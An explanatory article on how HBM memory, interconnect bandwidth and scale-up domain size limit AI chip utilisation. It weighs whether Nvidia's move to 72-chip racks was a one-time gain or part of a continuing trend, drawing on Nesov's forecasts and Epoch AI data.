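# Does growth in memory and interconnect sustain growth in AI compute?

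## How memory and networks limit an AI chip

AI chips are processors that specialise in the parallel arithmetic behind neural networks. The best-known families are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Buyers usually compare chips by how many floating-point operations they can perform per second (FLOP/s), where each operation is one multiplication or addition. This speed has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research group that tracks AI hardware.

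A faster processor helps little if data reach it too slowly. A language model's parameters, its billions of learned values, are stored in memory chips next to the processor, and a large model fills the memory of many processors at once. While such a model runs, the arithmetic units spend much of the time idle, waiting for data. Memory and the links between chips have also improved quickly. Some forecasters expect these improvements to add to the growth of AI compute every year, while others see a large one-time gain, mainly from Nvidia's move from eight-chip servers to 72-chip racks.

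### Memory beside the chip, links between chips

The memory in dispute is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. HBM is fast because its connection to the processor is wide. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) reports more than a thousand wires between one stack and its processor. Wiring that dense works only over very short distances, so the stacks have to sit along the processor's edges, and two of the four edges must stay free for other traffic. Keeping memory close also saves energy. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that one 64-bit read from off-chip memory uses 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an operation on the chip itself.

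The capacity of HBM, in bytes, and its bandwidth, the number of bytes per second a chip can read, limit different things. The H100, a 2022 Nvidia chip still commonly used for comparison, has 80 GB of memory and reads 3.35 TB per second, according to Nvidia's specifications. It needs about 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory once. For newer products, the word "chip" can be ambiguous. The unit on the circuit board is a package, which may hold one, two or four compute dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic), and vendors sometimes count each die as a GPU.

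Chips also have to exchange data with each other. A scale-up domain is a group of chips with links fast enough to let them work on one model almost as one chip; forum writers call its size the "world size". A slower scale-out network joins these domains into a cluster. *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, a comparison by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives figures for an eight-chip server from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100's. Each chip can send 900 GB per second to its neighbours in the server but only 50 GB per second, 18 times less, to chips outside it. Even the faster link carries data at only about a ninth of the rate at which a Blackwell chip can read its own memory.

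### Prefill and decode

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes the whole input in parallel in a phase called prefill, then generates the output one token at a time in a phase called decode, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

Decode would be hopelessly slow if the model had to process the entire text afresh for every token. The software avoids this by storing intermediate results, the "keys" and "values", for every earlier token. This store is the KV cache, and the model must read it again for each new token. Its size is

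KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 covers keys and values, and the KV heads are the parallel sets of them in each layer. For Llama 3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, Patel and Singh get 1.3 GB for a text of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for about 128,000. Long texts are now routine. In coding agents, which work through a task in many steps and keep the record of each, the context can quickly reach 300,000 tokens and sometimes passes a million, as Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, point out.

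Prefill uses each parameter once for every input token, so one read from memory is enough for hundreds or thousands of calculations, and arithmetic speed is the limit. During decode, a single request uses each parameter only once per read, so the chip has to wait for memory.

### The limit on decode

How much this costs follows from two lines of the H100's specification. The chip can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second (989 TFLOP/s). Nvidia prints 1,979, but that figure assumes a mode in which half the numbers in a regular pattern are zero, and ordinary work gets half of it. Dividing by the memory bandwidth:

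989 trillion operations per second ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes per second ≈ 295 operations per byte

Work that does fewer than 295 operations on each byte it reads cannot keep the chip busy. A parameter in 16-bit form takes two bytes. In decode, a single request does two operations with each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. That is one operation per byte, so the chip's utilisation, the share of its peak that the workload uses, is 1/295, or about 0.3%.

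An H100 serving a single conversation with the smaller Llama 3 8B must read the model's 16 GB of parameters for each token, which takes 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that token takes 16 microseconds. No improvement in arithmetic speed would make the conversation noticeably faster, while doubling the memory bandwidth would nearly double its speed.

Operators get around this by serving many requests together in a batch. One read of the parameters then serves every request, so the operations per byte rise in proportion to the batch size, with 100 requests giving 100 operations per byte. Jacob Austin and colleagues derive this rule in *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. They calculate that an H100 becomes busy at a batch size of 298, the same result from slightly rounder inputs. They also warn that H100s usually reach only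 80–85% of their official peak.

Batching does nothing for the KV cache. Each request has its own, so a bigger batch means more cache to store and more to read. Leaving arithmetic aside, the time to produce one token for every request in the batch is at least

(batch size × KV cache per request + size of the parameters) ÷ memory bandwidth

Memory capacity limits the batch size, and memory bandwidth limits how fast each user receives tokens. An H100 whose memory is full of parameters and caches has to read nearly all of it to generate each user's next token. This takes about 24 milliseconds, so each user gets at most about 42 tokens a second. An operator who has promised faster replies must leave part of the memory empty.

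*All About Transformer Inference*, another chapter of How To Scale Your Model, analyzes an older model, Llama 2 13B, running on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips with 128 GB of memory between them. In theory, the chips generate about 200 tokens a second for one request and 788 in total for sixteen, which fill the memory. Arithmetic would become the limit at a batch of 240 requests, but that batch would need more than 1,600 GB and would still yield only 964 tokens a second, because the chips would spend nearly all their time reading caches. With a cache one fifth the size, 64 requests fit in memory and yield 3,757 tokens a second. Meta shrank the cache in this way in later Llama models. The same chips could then deliver almost five times as much, so output per chip can rise without better hardware.

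Zhao and Liu find that, in practice, a chip's arithmetic and bandwidth can both be underused at once. They attribute this to memory capacity, which the usual analysis leaves out. The formula above would not give that result by itself, because under it a chip with a full memory is always reading. Fixed delays can leave both arithmetic and bandwidth underused, and these delays become more numerous once a model no longer fits on one chip.

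### Spreading a model over many chips

Llama 3 70B needs 140 GB for its parameters alone, as Janapa Reddi (2026), in *MLSYS·IM*, notes, so it cannot run in 16-bit form on one 80 GB H100. On two, 20 GB is left over for KV caches, enough for 14 requests of about 4,000 tokens. The pair would then run at about 4% of its peak. On eight H100s the parameters still take up 140 GB. That leaves 500 GB, which holds around 370 requests, and utilisation comes to roughly a quarter. Four times as many chips serve 26 times as many requests. (These are upper limits, with no allowance for the network or other overheads.)

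Most of that gain, which raised the number of requests per chip from 7 to about 46, can come only once for a given model. Spreading the model over more chips frees more of each chip's memory for caches, but the caches for just under 60 requests would fill all 80 GB. Utilisation falls again when texts are longer. With texts of 128,000 tokens, the eight chips have room for only 11 requests in total, and utilisation drops to about 3%, even counting the arithmetic on the caches.

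Mixture-of-experts models also increase the demand on memory relative to arithmetic. Such a model consists largely of separate blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, from the French company Mistral, has 46.7 billion parameters, of which 12.9 billion are active for each token. All 46.7 billion must stay in memory because the next token may need different experts, so the design reduces arithmetic but not memory use. In a large batch, every expert gets some tokens, so the chip reads all the parameters but does only the active share of the calculations for each request. The batch size needed to keep an H100 busy therefore rises from 295 to about 1,070.

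Engineers can divide a model among chips in several ways. Tensor parallelism cuts each matrix of parameters into pieces and gives one piece to each chip, so the chips have to combine their partial results in every layer. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips and sends each token's data to the chips that hold its experts. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, several consecutive layers, and only the output of the last of these layers has to go to the next chip or group. In training, developers also use data parallelism, in which several copies of the model work on different data.

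These methods need very different networks. Tensor and expert parallelism exchange data layer after layer and gain most from staying inside the scale-up domain, according to SemiAnalysis' *scale up vs scale out*. Pipeline parallelism sends so little data that it can use the slower network, but it needs more complicated software, and stages sit idle some of the time while they wait for one another. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s by combining 8-way tensor parallelism inside each server with 16-way pipeline parallelism and 128-way data parallelism.

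Communication between chips involves a fixed delay that more bandwidth does not reduce. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* puts this delay at 30 microseconds for one common kind of exchange among the eight H100s in a server, even when the message is a single byte. A model with 80 layers that combined results twice per layer would lose 4.8 milliseconds per token to this delay. Zhao and Liu still rank the links between chips behind memory bandwidth and capacity as a limit on inference, because the data passing between chips rarely fill a scale-up link. They expect that to change as developers spread larger models over more chips, and they consider the links a bigger constraint in training.

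### Three meanings of "compute"

Peak compute is the arithmetic a set of chips could do if they never had to wait for data. It equals the number of chips times the peak of each. Most statements about the growth of AI hardware refer to this quantity. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Inference capacity is how much output, or how many simultaneous requests, a set of chips can serve at a required speed. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, measures it by replaying the work of real coding agents on a system until replies become too slow, and reports the number of agents per megawatt. Epoch AI instead estimates it from chip specifications. Its index counts simultaneous agent requests, each with 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones, according to the Russian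 news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). By that index, the inference capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while their peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. Requests with such long contexts depend heavily on memory, so the result would differ for short chats.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, whereas the other two measures are rates. It is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For Llama 3 70B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, that gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers can increase training compute without better hardware by using more chips or running them for longer. Gains in inference capacity do not automatically carry over to training. In pretraining,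 the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, very large batches reuse each parameter many times, and Patel and colleagues describe arithmetic as the more common limit. Reinforcement learning, which improves a model by having it attempt tasks and scoring the results, is more like inference because it spends much of its time on decode.

### Steps and trends

The dispute over memory and networks comes down to one product:

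usable compute = number of chips × peak compute per chip × utilisation

Usable compute is the number of chips multiplied by the peak of each and by utilisation, so growth in any of these multiplies growth in the total. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, whereas the number of chips has no fixed ceiling and neither, for practical purposes, does the peak of each. If better memory and links raise utilisation from 5% to 40%, usable compute grows eightfold. After that, utilisation can rise by at most another factor of 2.5, or about 2 if real chips reach only 80–85% of their official peak.

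A one-time step raises the level of compute once without changing its later growth rate. A sustained trend is a gain that recurs every year, so it raises the growth rate. In both cases in the table, peak compute grows 2.5-fold a year. In the step case, utilisation jumps to 40% in the first year and stays there. In the trend case, it rises by the same factor, about 1.7, every year. The table shows compute relative to its level in year 0.

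| Year | Peak compute | Step: utilisation | Step: usable compute | Trend: utilisation | Trend: usable compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 1 | 5% | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 40% | 20 | 8% | 4.2 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 40% | 50 | 14% | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 40% | 125 | 24% | 74 |
| 4 | 39 | 40% | 313 | 40% | 313 |
| 5 | 98 | 40% | 781 | 67% | 1,314 |

In the step case, growth returns to 2.5 times a year from year 2. In the trend case, it stays at 4.2 times a year until year 6, when that rate would require 113% utilisation. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so increasing it cannot by itself sustain growth indefinitely.

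Memory growth still matters once utilisation is high, because utilisation can also fall. If each chip's peak compute grows by a factor of 1.6 a year while memory bandwidth stays flat, memory-limited decode gets no faster, and its utilisation falls by the same factor. If bandwidth also grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, utilisation stays constant, and usable compute grows as fast as peak compute but no faster. Much of the disagreement is about whether people mean that memory growth sustains the growth rate of usable compute or raises it.

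Two measurements cannot distinguish a step from a trend. In the table, growth from year 0 to year 4 is 313 times in both cases. A third measurement would be enough if the data were as clean as the table, but a step in the hardware reaches the installed base, meaning all the AI chips sold to date, only as new chips outnumber old ones. If the new design makes up half of the computing power sold in the first year and all of it afterwards, with old chips staying at 5% utilisation and new ones running at 40%, the usable compute of the installed base grows 7.8 times in the first year and 4.9 times in the second. Both figures are well above the 2.5 times growth in peak compute, though the hardware changed only once. The step becomes clear in the third and fourth years, when growth slows to 3.0 and 2.7 times. Epoch AI's comparison of 4.6 with 2.6 covers a single year, in which inference capacity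 per unit of peak compute rose by a factor of about 1.8, and either pattern could have produced it.

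## The view that the large gain came once

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, argued in April 2025 that the large gain would come only once, with Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks, which were about to arrive in large numbers. Nesov wrote that Blackwell "essentially fixes a bug in Ampere/Hopper design", referring to Nvidia's chip generations of 2020 and 2022, and that later hardware could not repeat the gain. The argument appeared in a comment under Yitz's *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (2025), a fictional scenario in which a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply of new chips, but Nesov expected a slowdown even without a war.

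The bug was that the scale-up domain was too small. Nvidia's standard servers linked eight chips, and Nesov held that the models worth training had become too large for them. The compute-optimal model size, which gives the best result for a given amount of training compute, rises as that compute rises. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, made the shortage of memory worse. Nesov expected a request to such a model in 2025 to generate about 50,000 tokens and to need about 100,000 in its KV cache. A server costs the same per hour however many requests share it, so each request is expensive when the server has room for only a few.

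A larger domain also speeds up each reply, because it lets tensor parallelism use more chips. Nesov judged 72 chips roughly sufficient for the models best suited to a $30 billion Blackwell training system. Much bigger training systems seemed unlikely before Rubin Ultra, a 144-chip rack that Nvidia had announced for 2027, so doubling the domain again would bring much less. (Nvidia named this rack NVL576 because it counted each of the four compute dies in a package as a GPU.)

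### The forecast

Nesov forecast that revenue and investment would keep climbing if reliable agents appeared, meaning AI systems good enough to automate AI research. Without them, the cost of a single training system would stall at around $100 billion for several years, and compute would then grow only as fast as chips improved.

A few weeks later Nesov worked out the numbers in a post, *Slowdown After 2028*. They describe the largest training systems of each period:

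| Year | Chips | Peak 16-bit FLOP/s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 (Ampere) | 7 × 10¹⁸ | not given |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 (Hopper) | 1 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028, if the trend holds | not given | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |

From 2022 to 2026, peak compute grows about 3.55-fold a year. Most of that comes from spending, which rises 2.35-fold a year between the 2024 and 2026 systems, while compute per dollar improves only about 1.4-fold a year. Nesov thought a $140 billion system was borderline plausible in 2028, but that the $770 billion system the trend would require in 2030 was out of reach without a transformative commercial success. Once spending levels off, compute grows only about 1.4-fold a year. It would then take another 22 years to repeat the 2,000-fold growth from 2022 to 2028.

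This calculation multiplies the number of chips by their peak compute and assumes 40% utilisation. It includes no gain from memory or links, so the slowdown follows from budgets alone. The claim about Blackwell matters because better memory and links might offset flat budgets. In Epoch AI's one-year comparison, inference capacity per unit of peak compute rose by a factor of about 1.8. After spending levelled off, inference capacity would still grow about 2.5-fold a year if that gain recurred every year, but only 1.4-fold a year if it came once.

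Some readers of the post thought 1.4-fold annual growth was too low. One expected chip production to keep growing 1.3-fold a year and hardware to improve 1.2-fold, for combined growth of 1.56-fold a year. Lower profit margins at Nvidia would also help, although according to a calculation in a reply, eliminating every avoidable margin would save only 2.8 of the 22 years.

### When a larger domain stops helping

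The gain runs out for the same reason as it did for Llama 3 70B on H100s. If a domain holds one copy of a model and fills the rest of its memory with KV caches, then

requests per chip = (M − W/N) ÷ K

where M is the memory of one chip, W the size of the model's parameters, N the number of chips in the domain and K the cache of one request. Each chip stores 1/N of the parameters and has the remainder free.

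The table below uses M = 192 GB, the full capacity of a Blackwell chip according to a 2024 article in The Next Platform, a trade publication. It uses K = 5 GB, about 15,000 tokens of cache for Llama 3 70B. A 1.4 TB model could have 1.4 trillion parameters of one byte each.

| Chips in domain | 0.7 TB model | 1.4 TB model | 10 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20.9 | 3.4 | does not fit |
| 72 | 36.5 | 34.5 | 10.6 |
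| 144 | 37.4 | 36.5 | 24.5 |
| No limit | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 |

For the 1.4 TB model, going from 8 chips to 72 raises the number of requests per chip tenfold, but going from 72 to 144 adds only 6%. The parameters take up 175 of each chip's 192 GB on 8 chips and 19 GB on 72, so doubling the number of chips again frees only another 10 GB on each. The number of requests per chip cannot exceed M/K, the number that would fit if the memory held only caches.

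Output per chip also rises tenfold. A full memory takes the same time to read whatever its mix of parameters and caches, so each user gets tokens at the same speed in both cases, and the rack serves ten times as many users per chip. K cancels out, so its value does not affect the ratio.

The gain from a larger domain depends heavily on the size of the model. A 0.7 TB model gains only a factor of 1.7 from the move from eight chips to 72, because it already fits comfortably into eight. A 10 TB model does not fit into eight, and it gains a factor of 2.3 from the second step, from 72 to 144. In general, doubling the domain adds more than 10% only if the parameters fill more than a sixth of its memory. A 72-chip rack has 13.8 TB, so the threshold is about 2.3 TB. Nesov's conclusion holds for models below that size but not for models well above it.

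How soon models cross the border depends on how fast training compute grows. If developers keep the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed, the best model size grows with the square root of training compute. It would then grow from 1.4 TB to 10 TB in about three years if compute grows 3.55-fold a year, and in nearly twelve if compute grows 1.4-fold a year. The claim that 72 chips will stay sufficient is therefore much more likely to hold if spending levels off as forecast.

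Speed per user follows the same pattern. Eight Blackwell chips take 22 milliseconds per token just to read 1.4 TB of parameters, while 72 chips take 2.4 milliseconds and 144 chips take 1.2. Going from eight chips to 72 therefore saves about 19 milliseconds per token, and going from 72 to 144 saves about one.

The formula reserves memory only for parameters and caches, and it assumes that both divide evenly among the chips, with each cache stored once. It ignores the limit on each chip's arithmetic, which a large enough batch will reach. It also assumes that communication takes no time. Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, found that the time for reading memory and doing arithmetic falls nearly in proportion as chips are added. They found that communication time stays roughly constant under the simplest way of dividing the matrices, and falls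 only with the square root of the number of chips under a better one. The gain from very large domains is therefore smaller than the table suggests.

Operators can also spread a model over several eight-chip servers and accept the slower network between them, so the limit at the edge of the domain is less strict than the formula assumes. The true penalty for a small domain is therefore smaller than a factor of ten, and it consists of time spent on communication.

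Only the gain from adding chips saturates. If each chip's memory doubled to 384 GB, a 72-chip rack could hold 73 requests per chip for the 1.4 TB model, slightly more than twice as many as at 192 GB. So Nesov's argument about domains can be entirely right even if growth in memory per chip keeps adding capacity with every generation.

### Was the small domain a bug?

Another commenter in the thread, Paragox, saw nothing in Hopper that needed fixing and argued that its chips could have worked in 72-chip domains if Nvidia had allowed it. Nesov had already conceded that a 256-chip Hopper system existed in theory, and guessed that it never shipped because hardly anyone was running long reasoning traces in 2022–2024.

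The history in The Next Platform supports much of this. Nvidia's DGX-2 server of 2018 linked sixteen chips. For Ampere, in 2020, Nvidia doubled the speed of each chip's links, which left the server's switches with enough capacity for only eight. Hopper's links were faster again, and its servers still linked eight chips. The 256-chip design added switches outside the servers and would have pooled 20 TB of HBM, more than a 72-chip Blackwell rack has, but no one, including Nvidia, put it into production.

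"Bug" is therefore an imprecise word for a trade-off in which Nvidia chose faster links over more links. The disadvantage of that choice grew as models got larger. On sixteen Hopper chips in two servers, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion parameters spent about 60% of the time on communication, according to The Next Platform's account of Nvidia's presentation. Eliminating all of that communication would make the work 2.5 times faster, which is the largest gain possible from reducing communication.

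The same article gives a reason other than saturation for the gain coming in one step. At these speeds copper cables reach about as far as the other end of a rack. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that optical parts for the links inside the Blackwell rack would have drawn 20 kilowatts. The whole rack uses 120. Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's data-centre computing business, estimated that a mixture of copper and optics would make the network six times as expensive. Blackwell's switches can in principle link 576 chips, but Buck described that limit, like Hopper's 256, as one for research. When Nvidia extended the links from the server to the rack, it used up the distance that cheap copper cables can cover. SemiAnalysis (2026) reported that Nvidia has since announced optical systems that span several racks, including one with the Rubin Ultra generation.

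Paragox also wondered whether the one-time gain was Blackwell's support for 4-bit numbers, and doubted that formats would stop at 4 bits, since networks might eventually settle at around 2 bits per parameter. Nesov answered that the bug was the size of the domain and did not discuss number formats. They deserve more attention, because halving the bits per parameter shrinks a 1.4 TB model to 0.7 TB. In an eight-chip server, this alone raises requests per chip from 3.4 to 20.9, while in a 72-chip rack it adds 6%.

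Smaller number formats and larger domains relieve the same shortage, so whichever comes first produces most of the gain. When both arrive together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Number formats also can't keep shrinking for long, since going from 4 bits to 2 is only one halving. Storing the caches in fewer bits is different, because it shrinks K and helps domains of every size.

A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* argues that Moore's law, the decades-long doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, was probably built largely from "one-time" factors, and that people call a factor one-time when it is the one they know about. Unrelated steps can add up to a trend, which is a good reason to doubt that no similar gain will follow just because this one cannot recur. But both saturation and the limited reach of copper count against a repeat of the gain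 from domain size at the same model size.

### Google's larger domains

If the shortfall was specific to Nvidia, a company that had always built large domains should have had the benefit earlier and had no such shortfall to fix in 2025. Google is close to being such a company. *TPU v4* (2023) describes a Google machine with 4,096 chips in a 3D torus, a grid in which each chip connects only to its nearest neighbours in three dimensions and opposite ends of the grid are joined. Copper connects the 64 chips within a rack, and optical links run from the rack's outer faces to switches that connect it to other racks. Each rack needs 96 optical links, or 1.5 per chip, which helps explain how Google could use optics on a scale that Nvidia considered too expensive.

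Google also used such domains for inference. In 2022, the year Nvidia released the H100, Pope and colleagues ran PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on 64 linked TPU v4 chips and generated a token every 29 milliseconds at small batch sizes. That domain was nearly as large as the one Nvidia later introduced with Blackwell.

The size of a pod, Google's word for a full domain, varied across later TPU generations. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists 8,960 chips per pod for the TPU v5p, 256 for the next generation, Trillium, and 9,216 for Ironwood. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google offered Ironwood to cloud customers in units of 256 or 9,216 chips. Chip counts can be a misleading guide to a domain's total memory, though. A Trillium chip has 32 GB of memory, so a pod of 256 holds less than 9 TB, well below the 13.8 TB of a Blackwell rack.

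Ironwood and Blackwell both have 192 GB per chip, so they can be compared directly. For a 1.4 TB model, the formula gives 37.3 requests per chip in Google's smaller Ironwood unit, which has 256 chips, and 34.5 in Nvidia's rack, a negligible difference. For a 10 TB model, Nvidia's rack is short of memory again. It would have room for 10.6 requests per chip, while the Ironwood unit would have room for 30.6, almost three times as many.

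A torus is a weaker network than its number of chips suggests. In Nvidia's rack, switches connect every chip with every other. In a 256-chip Ironwood unit, which is a 4 × 8 × 8 torus, data may have to cross ten links to reach the farthest chip. Expert parallelism suffers most, because any token may need experts on distant chips. But SemiAnalysis reports that the delay on Blackwell's links is several times that of TPU and Trainium links, so counting the links crossed overstates the torus's disadvantage.

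Google abandoned the torus for inference in 2026. Its TPU 8i uses a layout called Boardfly, in which optical switches link small groups of fully connected chips. For 1,024 chips, this cuts the longest path from 16 links to seven, according to Tom's Hardware. The inference pod grew 4.5-fold to 1,152 chips, and according to xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8*, the larger domain should speed up big models. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, claims 80% better performance per dollar than Ironwood.

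The extra chips cannot account for much of that. With memory per chip held constant, going from 256 chips to 1,152 adds 2% to the requests per chip for a 1.4 TB model and 20% for a 10 TB model. But Google also raised memory per chip from 192 to 288 GB, doubled the speed of the links and shortened the paths between chips. Vahdat's figure is a vendor's claim and mixes these changes with prices, so it is weak evidence for the effect of any one of them. But it fits the idea that a company without a small-domain problem can still gain from memory and networks, though by less than a factor of ten.

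The sudden gain from moving to rack scale was mainly Nvidia's, and other vendors are making the move at other times. In *Vera Rubin*, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) note that Google's TPU reached rack scale before Nvidia's Blackwell and that Amazon's Trainium 3 and AMD's Helios racks were catching up. Because the dates differ, industry-wide figures show something closer to a gradual rise. That rise still ends when the last large vendor has moved to racks, unless models become too large for the racks before then.

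### The forecast by late 2026

Nesov expects the slowdown to begin when spending on single training systems levels off, which the 2025 posts placed between 2027 and 2029, so it is not due yet. Epoch AI's growth figure for new chips, 2.5-fold a year, is still far above the 1.4-fold that Nesov expects once budgets stop rising. However, Epoch AI's figure covers all buyers, while Nesov's covers the largest single systems.

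The condition about agents has become harder to apply. Nesov's standard was automated AI research and the investment it would attract, and in April 2025 Nesov thought that not even the leading companies had evidence of when it would come. Agents now do a growing share of the research at those companies, but people still direct it. This is well past the stagnation in Nesov's pessimistic branch but short of what the optimistic branch requires. If spending keeps climbing because agents earn enough to pay for it, that will not refute Nesov's forecast of a slowdown, which was conditional on such agents not arriving.

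The claim that Rubin Ultra cannot repeat Blackwell's gain is still untested, because the larger rack has reportedly been delayed to 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) adds that Nvidia dropped a stopgap design, which would leave the largest Rubin Ultra domain of 2027 no bigger than the racks already on sale. Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact. If the report is right, Nvidia's domains will have grown from eight packages to 72 and stayed there for about three years. That would look like a one-time gain, but the plateau would be due to manufacturing trouble rather than saturation.

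The assumption about model size has held up less well. In 2025 Nesov wrote that domains should not become too small again, but by 2026 was considering models with tens of trillions of parameters. Models that large would strain a 72-chip rack much as earlier models strained the eight-chip server.

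## The view that memory and network growth is a continuing trend

Larger and faster memory on each chip keeps helping even after a model fits comfortably into a domain, when enlarging the domain no longer helps. Chipmakers have continued to supply it. In *Scaling the Memory Wall*, Patel and colleagues observed that AI chip roadmaps commonly add more stacks of HBM, taller stacks and faster generations of memory. For Nvidia, they trace memory per chip from 80 GB on the A100, a 2020 chip, to the 1,024 GB that Nvidia planned in 2025 for Rubin Ultra, due in 2027. That would be growth of about 1.4-fold a year.

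Nvidia is spending as if the pattern will continue. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), the company attributed the increase mainly to memory purchases spread over several years. Nvidia (2026) also claims that Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, has ten times Blackwell's throughput for AI agents. If that held in general, the large gain would already have happened twice.

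### Total bandwidth since 2022

The most direct measurement of the trend comes from Epoch AI, which added up the memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the total at roughly 70 million TB per second at the end of 2025, after growing 4.1-fold a year. Epoch AI treats this total as a rough proxy for the world's capacity to serve AI models.

For each quarter, Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips of each model from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei by that model's memory bandwidth. A million H100s, for example, add 3.35 million TB per second. Nvidia's Hopper chips were the hardest to count by model, because the company's accounts combine the H100 with the H200, a 2024 version with 76% more memory. Epoch AI assumed that the H200's share of Hopper shipments followed an S-shaped curve, which it fitted to six public clues. For instance, press reports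 implied that the share was about 5% in the second quarter of 2024 and just over half by the fourth.

Epoch AI gives 90% ranges of 68–75 million TB per second for the total and 4.0–4.5 for the yearly growth factor. These ranges reflect uncertainty about which versions of each chip buyers received, and they are narrow because the versions differ little. They do not account for shipped chips that are not in use, either because some sit idle for months before being switched on or because older ones wear out.

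The 4.1-fold growth rate describes the period fairly but is a poor forecast, partly because a running total that starts in 2022 grows unusually fast in its early years. If yearly shipments grew by a steady factor of 2.5, the total would grow 3.5-fold in the second year, 2.8-fold in the third and 2.6-fold in the fourth. The period also includes a surge in sales of computing power in 2023, after which growth settled at about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

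Bandwidth's 4.1-fold annual growth is more informative when compared with growth in total computing power, because the same distortions affect both. Epoch AI finds that total computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Bandwidth per unit of compute therefore rose by about 24% a year, and only this part of bandwidth's growth is not already reflected in compute statistics.

The totals support the same conclusion. Seventy million TB per second is the bandwidth of about 21 million H100s. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) reported that the world's AI chips had the arithmetic speed of just over 15 million H100s. Relative to its arithmetic speed, the average chip therefore had up to 1.4 times the bandwidth of an H100. This gain is small compared with the growth in the number of chips.

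Another estimate gives less support to the idea that memory adds to growth. Epoch AI modelled how many tokens per second the world's chips could generate, calibrated the model against real benchmarks, and found that this capacity more than triples each year, a rate that is hard to distinguish from the growth in compute.

### From the H100 to Rubin

The table gives figures per package. Link speeds are the sum of both directions, as vendors report them, so Blackwell's 900 GB/s each way appears as 1.8 TB/s.

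| Chip | First shipments | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link speed | Domain size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 8 |
| Nvidia H200 | mid-2024 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 8 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | late 2024 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 8 or 72 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2025 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 8 or 72 |
| Nvidia Rubin | August 2026 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 3 TB/s | 72 |
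| AMD MI455X, as announced | planned for late 2026 | 432 GB | 19.6 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 72 |
| Google Ironwood | 2025 | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s | 1.2 TB/s | up to 9,216 |

(GB200 and GB300 are the names of the B200 and B300 when Nvidia combines them with its own CPUs, as in the 72-chip racks.)

First shipments can come long before large volumes. Microsoft had a Blackwell rack running in October 2024, according to Lockwood's *GTC 2026 recap* (2026), but OpenAI released its first model trained on such racks more than a year later. Rubin has moved faster. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reports that the first paid-for racks shipped in August 2026. By November, Rubin racks were running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

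Every new chip improved on its predecessor in at least one measure, but no measure improved every time. Memory bandwidth did not change from the B200 to the B300, memory capacity did not change from the B300 to Rubin, and Nvidia's NVLink domain has stayed at 72 packages since Blackwell. The case for a continuing trend is that when one measure stops improving, another improves.

### A different means each time

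Nvidia's memory bandwidth rose from 3.35 TB per second in the H100 to 8 TB per second in Blackwell because of two changes of similar effect. Blackwell has eight stacks of HBM instead of five, which multiplies bandwidth by 1.6, and faster signalling multiplies it by another 1.5.

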